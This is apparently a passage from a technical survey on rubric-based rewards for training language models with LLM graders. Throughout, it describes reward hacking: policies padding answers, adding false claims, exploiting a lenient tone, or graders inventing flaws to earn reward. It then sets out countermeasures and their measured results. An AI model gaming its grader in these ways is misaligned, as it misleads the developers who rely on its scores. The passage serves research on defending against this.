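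In training, one marked example could be used to grade every answer to its prompt, but each new prompt would need its own. Because marked examples take so much work to produce, the benchmark has them for only 245 of its 1,346 tasks. It uses them only for evaluation, so their effect on a policy trained with them is unknown.

### Checking the grader's criticisms

A grader trained only to give correct scores can reach them for the wrong reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in training a grader for mathematical proofs. The grader lists a proof's flaws and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. If rewarded only for matching experts' scores, it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a flaw and missing the real one.

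They therefore had experts mark the grader's criticisms and trained a second model on those marks. This model checks whether the alleged flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The grader's reward then became

reward = format × (1 − |grader's score − expert's score|) × quality of the criticism

where format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model itself measured the quality, after the grader had trained against it, so the improvement may be partly an illusion.

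The second model also made it possible to label new proofs without experts. The grader analyses each proof many times, and the second model checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass this check, the proof receives that score. If the second model confirms no flaws, the proof is labelled correct. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

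For flaws that are hard to find, running the grader several times and having a second model check every reported flaw works better than majority voting. Suppose the grader detects a certain flaw in 20% of its analyses. A majority of nine analyses would report it only 2% of the time, but at least one of the nine would report it 87% of the time. Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so the second model can reject most false alarms. If the grader never detects the flaw, more analyses don't help.

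With a search over many candidate proofs, the final policy scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked its best proofs, which makes the result more convincing than most in this area. Mathematicians usually agree on a flaw once someone has pointed it out, but two lawyers may disagree about whether a memo's choice of precedent is a flaw at all. A second model would then have no reliable judgment to learn from.

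A grader can also check its own verdicts. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a grader critiques its first judgement for a named bias and then judges again. This raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy from 0.764 to 0.916 on a test of bias towards long answers, and across models it usually worked better than criticism from a separate model trained to detect bias. But someone has to name the bias, and a policy may find one that nobody has thought of.

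### Adding criteria while the policy trains

If the grader can't be improved, the designer can change what it rewards. OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, adds criteria during training by comparing the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version, so the new criteria can cover tricks the policy has only just learned.

Adding criteria based on comparisons between answers raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, from 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone to 55.0%. Adding criteria based on single answers gave 48.1%, so comparing answers seems to matter. Much of the gain may come from longer answers, because the win rate corrected for length rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. The same grader also has to judge both the old and new criteria. Across the graders that Rezaei and colleagues tested, the average probability of ranking a met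 criterion above an unmet one was 0.811 on general rubrics and 0.768 on expert ones, so the grader is less able to judge the criteria that this method adds to expert rubrics.

DR Tulu, a method for training models to write research reports, also updates its rubrics during training. According to Ryu and colleagues, the rubrics draw on search results and cover both useful content the policy finds and bad habits it develops.

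### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* instead removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO could not compare them otherwise. The removed criteria change at the next step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns reward every time.

Randomly dropping criteria adds noise to the reward without changing which answers it favours on average. The noise is greatest for answers whose lead comes from a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on the full rubric because it meets one criterion with a weight of 10, and another leads by 10 because it meets five criteria with a weight of 2 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both average a lead of 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the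 first answer and 2.2 for the second. The policy should therefore learn broad improvements more steadily than narrow tricks, although the researchers offer this only as an intuition.

In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen3-8B during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference grader. The table shows the scores the reference grader gave Qwen3-8B on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

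| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score, but it slowed the decline after the peak. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Even with dropout, the science policy ended far below its peak, so stopping ordinary training at the right moment would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. A panel of reference graders or the self-internalization gap can help identify when to stop. Dropout is most useful when a developer has neither, and it adds no grading work because the grader still judges the whole rubric in one call.

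Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together in only 12.5% of steps. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that share to 50%, and it further improved scores late in training at every model size. But dropping criteria doesn't protect against a bias that affects all of them. If a confident tone makes the grader more lenient on every criterion, the policy benefits from that tone no matter which criteria are dropped.

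The researchers also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish a group's answers. Its late score in medicine was 27.0, lower than with no intervention. They suspect that the criteria that best distinguish answers are often the ones the policy is learning to exploit. If so, grading only the most informative criteria to save money carries a similar risk.

### Penalising unneeded and false content

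In an ordinary rubric, an extra sentence can earn points but seldom loses any. Ryu and colleagues therefore added a measure of precision:

precision = number of sentences that are both needed and true ÷ number of sentences

The grader judges directly whether each sentence is true. Since it was poor at judging directly whether a sentence is needed, the researchers gave each criterion one point of credit and divided it equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If three sentences all recommend rehydration solution, each gets a third of a point. A sentence counts as needed if its total credit reaches a cut-off that the grader sets for that answer. With R for the weighted share of criteria met and P for precision,

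reward = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

where a larger β gives more weight to the criteria. Suppose an answer meets 80% of its rubric in ten sentences, eight of which are needed and true. With β = 1, its reward is 0.80. The policy then adds ten sentences, one of which earns another 10% of the rubric while the rest are padding. The ordinary reward would rise to 0.90, but precision falls to 9/20 and the new reward falls to 0.60.

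The table compares policies trained on medical rubrics with different rewards. GPT-5.4 did the final grading. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, given no rubric, chose the trained policy's answers over the original policy's.

| Reward | Rubric met | Precision | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
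| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Two criteria added, "necessary" and "factually correct" | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference over the original policy's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Rubric and precision, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Adding two criteria that asked for necessary and correct content had almost no effect, while checking each sentence for necessity and correctness changed the policy completely. Rewarding answers that the grader preferred overall did nearly as well on win rate, but the resulting policy met much less of the rubric.

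For the win rate, GPT-5.4 followed instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues that favour short, accurate answers, which suits this reward. With different instructions, GPT-5.4 still preferred the new policy's answers 84.8% of the time, but rated them about as factually correct as the original policy's. The method seems to stop the policy from adding false claims to cover more of the rubric, without making it more knowledgeable. The method also can't penalise a false claim that the grader judges to be true.

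### Requiring evidence for each point

Fan and Yoon address undeserved credit more directly. Their grader gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the answer or other permitted evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. In the stent example, the grader may still wrongly mark the criterion as satisfied, but the credit is zero if it detects that the question about location is missing. The method also revises unclear criteria and changes their weights during training.

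On PubMedQA, where each question has a known answer of yes, no or maybe, this method did much better than ordinary GRPO. The table also includes Dr. GRPO, which changes the training algorithm instead of the reward.

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Fan and Yoon's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0% | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

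The lead is 6 to 20 points over GRPO but less than 2 over Dr. GRPO. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Removing only the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.6 on a set of questions about dental X-rays.

A stricter option is to give no reward unless the answer meets every criterion. A policy trained this way by He and colleagues scored 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for one trained with partial credit, although their benchmark also counts only perfect answers. The all-or-nothing rule stops a policy from making up for a crucial omission by meeting easier criteria. With a weak grader, however, it also withholds the reward from more answers that deserve it. If the grader recognises each met criterion 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all seven criteria is rewarded only about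 70% of the time.

### Replacing judgement with a check

The safest remedy is to check a criterion by calculation or testing instead of with a grader, because a policy's persuasive writing can't change the result. For mathematics, the strictest check is a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program verifies that each step follows from the previous ones, so a proof with a gap fails however convincing it sounds. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question, since the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

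Checking only the final answer is weaker because, as Shao and colleagues point out, a model can reach the right number through faulty logic or luck, and many problems require an argument rather than a number.

Professional tasks usually mix parts that a program can check with parts that it can't. One task in *Xpertbench* is to compare two American defence companies, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. A program could check the ratio of new orders to sales that the answer calculates for each company, but not the explanation of what can be learned about the companies' technology and market position from their most profitable divisions. That's because there is no single correct explanation to compare it with, and a good analyst might emphasise something that the rubric's author never considered.

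A grader that runs code can check the ratio and judge the rest. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers such graders, which build a verdict from explicit checks. But if the calculations get most of the weight in the reward because they are easy to check, the policy will learn to calculate well and explain badly.

Fan and Yoon use a check that works on ordinary prose. Before training, they turn the facts in a reference answer into multiple-choice questions. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, then tries to answer them using only the policy's answer, and a program counts how many it gets right. Fan and Yoon discard any question the small model can answer without reading the policy's answer. The check rewards facts that a reader can find in the text, so praise and reassurance earn nothing. But it needs a reference answer, and it doesn't penalise false statements that no question covers.

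### Correcting the average with a few expert labels

Experts can't mark every answer in a training run, but a small marked sample can correct a grader's estimate of how good a policy is on average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse methods of this kind. The basic version is

corrected average = grader's average over all answers + average of (expert's verdict − grader's verdict) over the marked sample

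Suppose a grader passes 70% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the grader passes 71% and an expert passes 62%. The grader's pass rate is 9 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 61%.

The correction is needed even when agreement is high. A grader that agrees with experts on 85% of answers can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further assumptions, we can trust it to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

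The number of expert labels a grader saves depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the experts'. If grader verdicts are almost unlimited, the best method needs only 1 − ρ² times as many expert labels as an estimate without the grader. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and 0.9 saves 81%.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader can save at most half of the labels if it is no more accurate than the model it judges. For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the grader also gets 100 verdicts wrong. Even if the grader catches all 100 wrong answers, it must reject 100 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Its verdicts then have a correlation of 0.67 with the correct verdicts, which saves 44% of the labels. In the paper's experiments, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when the best models of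 the time judged much weaker ones.

The corrections also go out of date. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not work equally well for different models. After a few hundred training steps, a policy is in effect a different model, so a developer would need new expert labels at each checkpoint. The same experts may not be available, and a new group would give somewhat different marks, as *EuroExec* (2026) notes in a study of business decisions.

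### What the theorem means for the reward

The theorem is about measuring a policy's average quality, which is a different problem from rewarding individual answers. The correction measures how generous the grader is overall, but training depends on which of the policy's answers are better than the others. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so taking 9 points off every answer would leave all the advantages unchanged.

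Correcting each criterion separately would change the advantages. If experts have estimated t and f for a criterion, the designer can replace the verdict g with (g − f) ÷ (t − f), which is right on average if the errors are random. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, "met" counts as 1.06 and "not met" as −0.12. But if t − f is only 0.11, the formula magnifies every verdict on that criterion ninefold, including the wrong ones. It also can't correct errors that the policy has learned to provoke, because those errors change f for only some answers.

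The theorem also doesn't limit how much a policy can learn from a weaker grader. Kenton and colleagues' policy, for example, became more accurate than its grader before its accuracy started to decline. But the theorem does imply that it is harder to tell when such a policy has stopped improving, because the grader saves fewer expert labels as the policy catches up with it.

Detecting a decline takes many expert labels. Suppose a policy's true pass rate is about 60%, experts mark 200 different answers at each of two checkpoints, and using the grader halves the number of labels needed, which is the maximum reduction. A true fall of 5 percentage points would then be only 1.4 times the standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 marked answers per checkpoint, it would be 3.2 times the standard error.

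Expert labels can improve the reward if they show which criteria the grader can't judge. If the grader passes good and bad answers almost equally often on a criterion, that criterion adds noise to the reward and gives the policy something to exploit. If better wording, training or checks don't help, the designer can leave the criterion out of the reward and have experts judge it at the end. The policy then gets no training on that criterion, but it also doesn't learn to fake meeting it.
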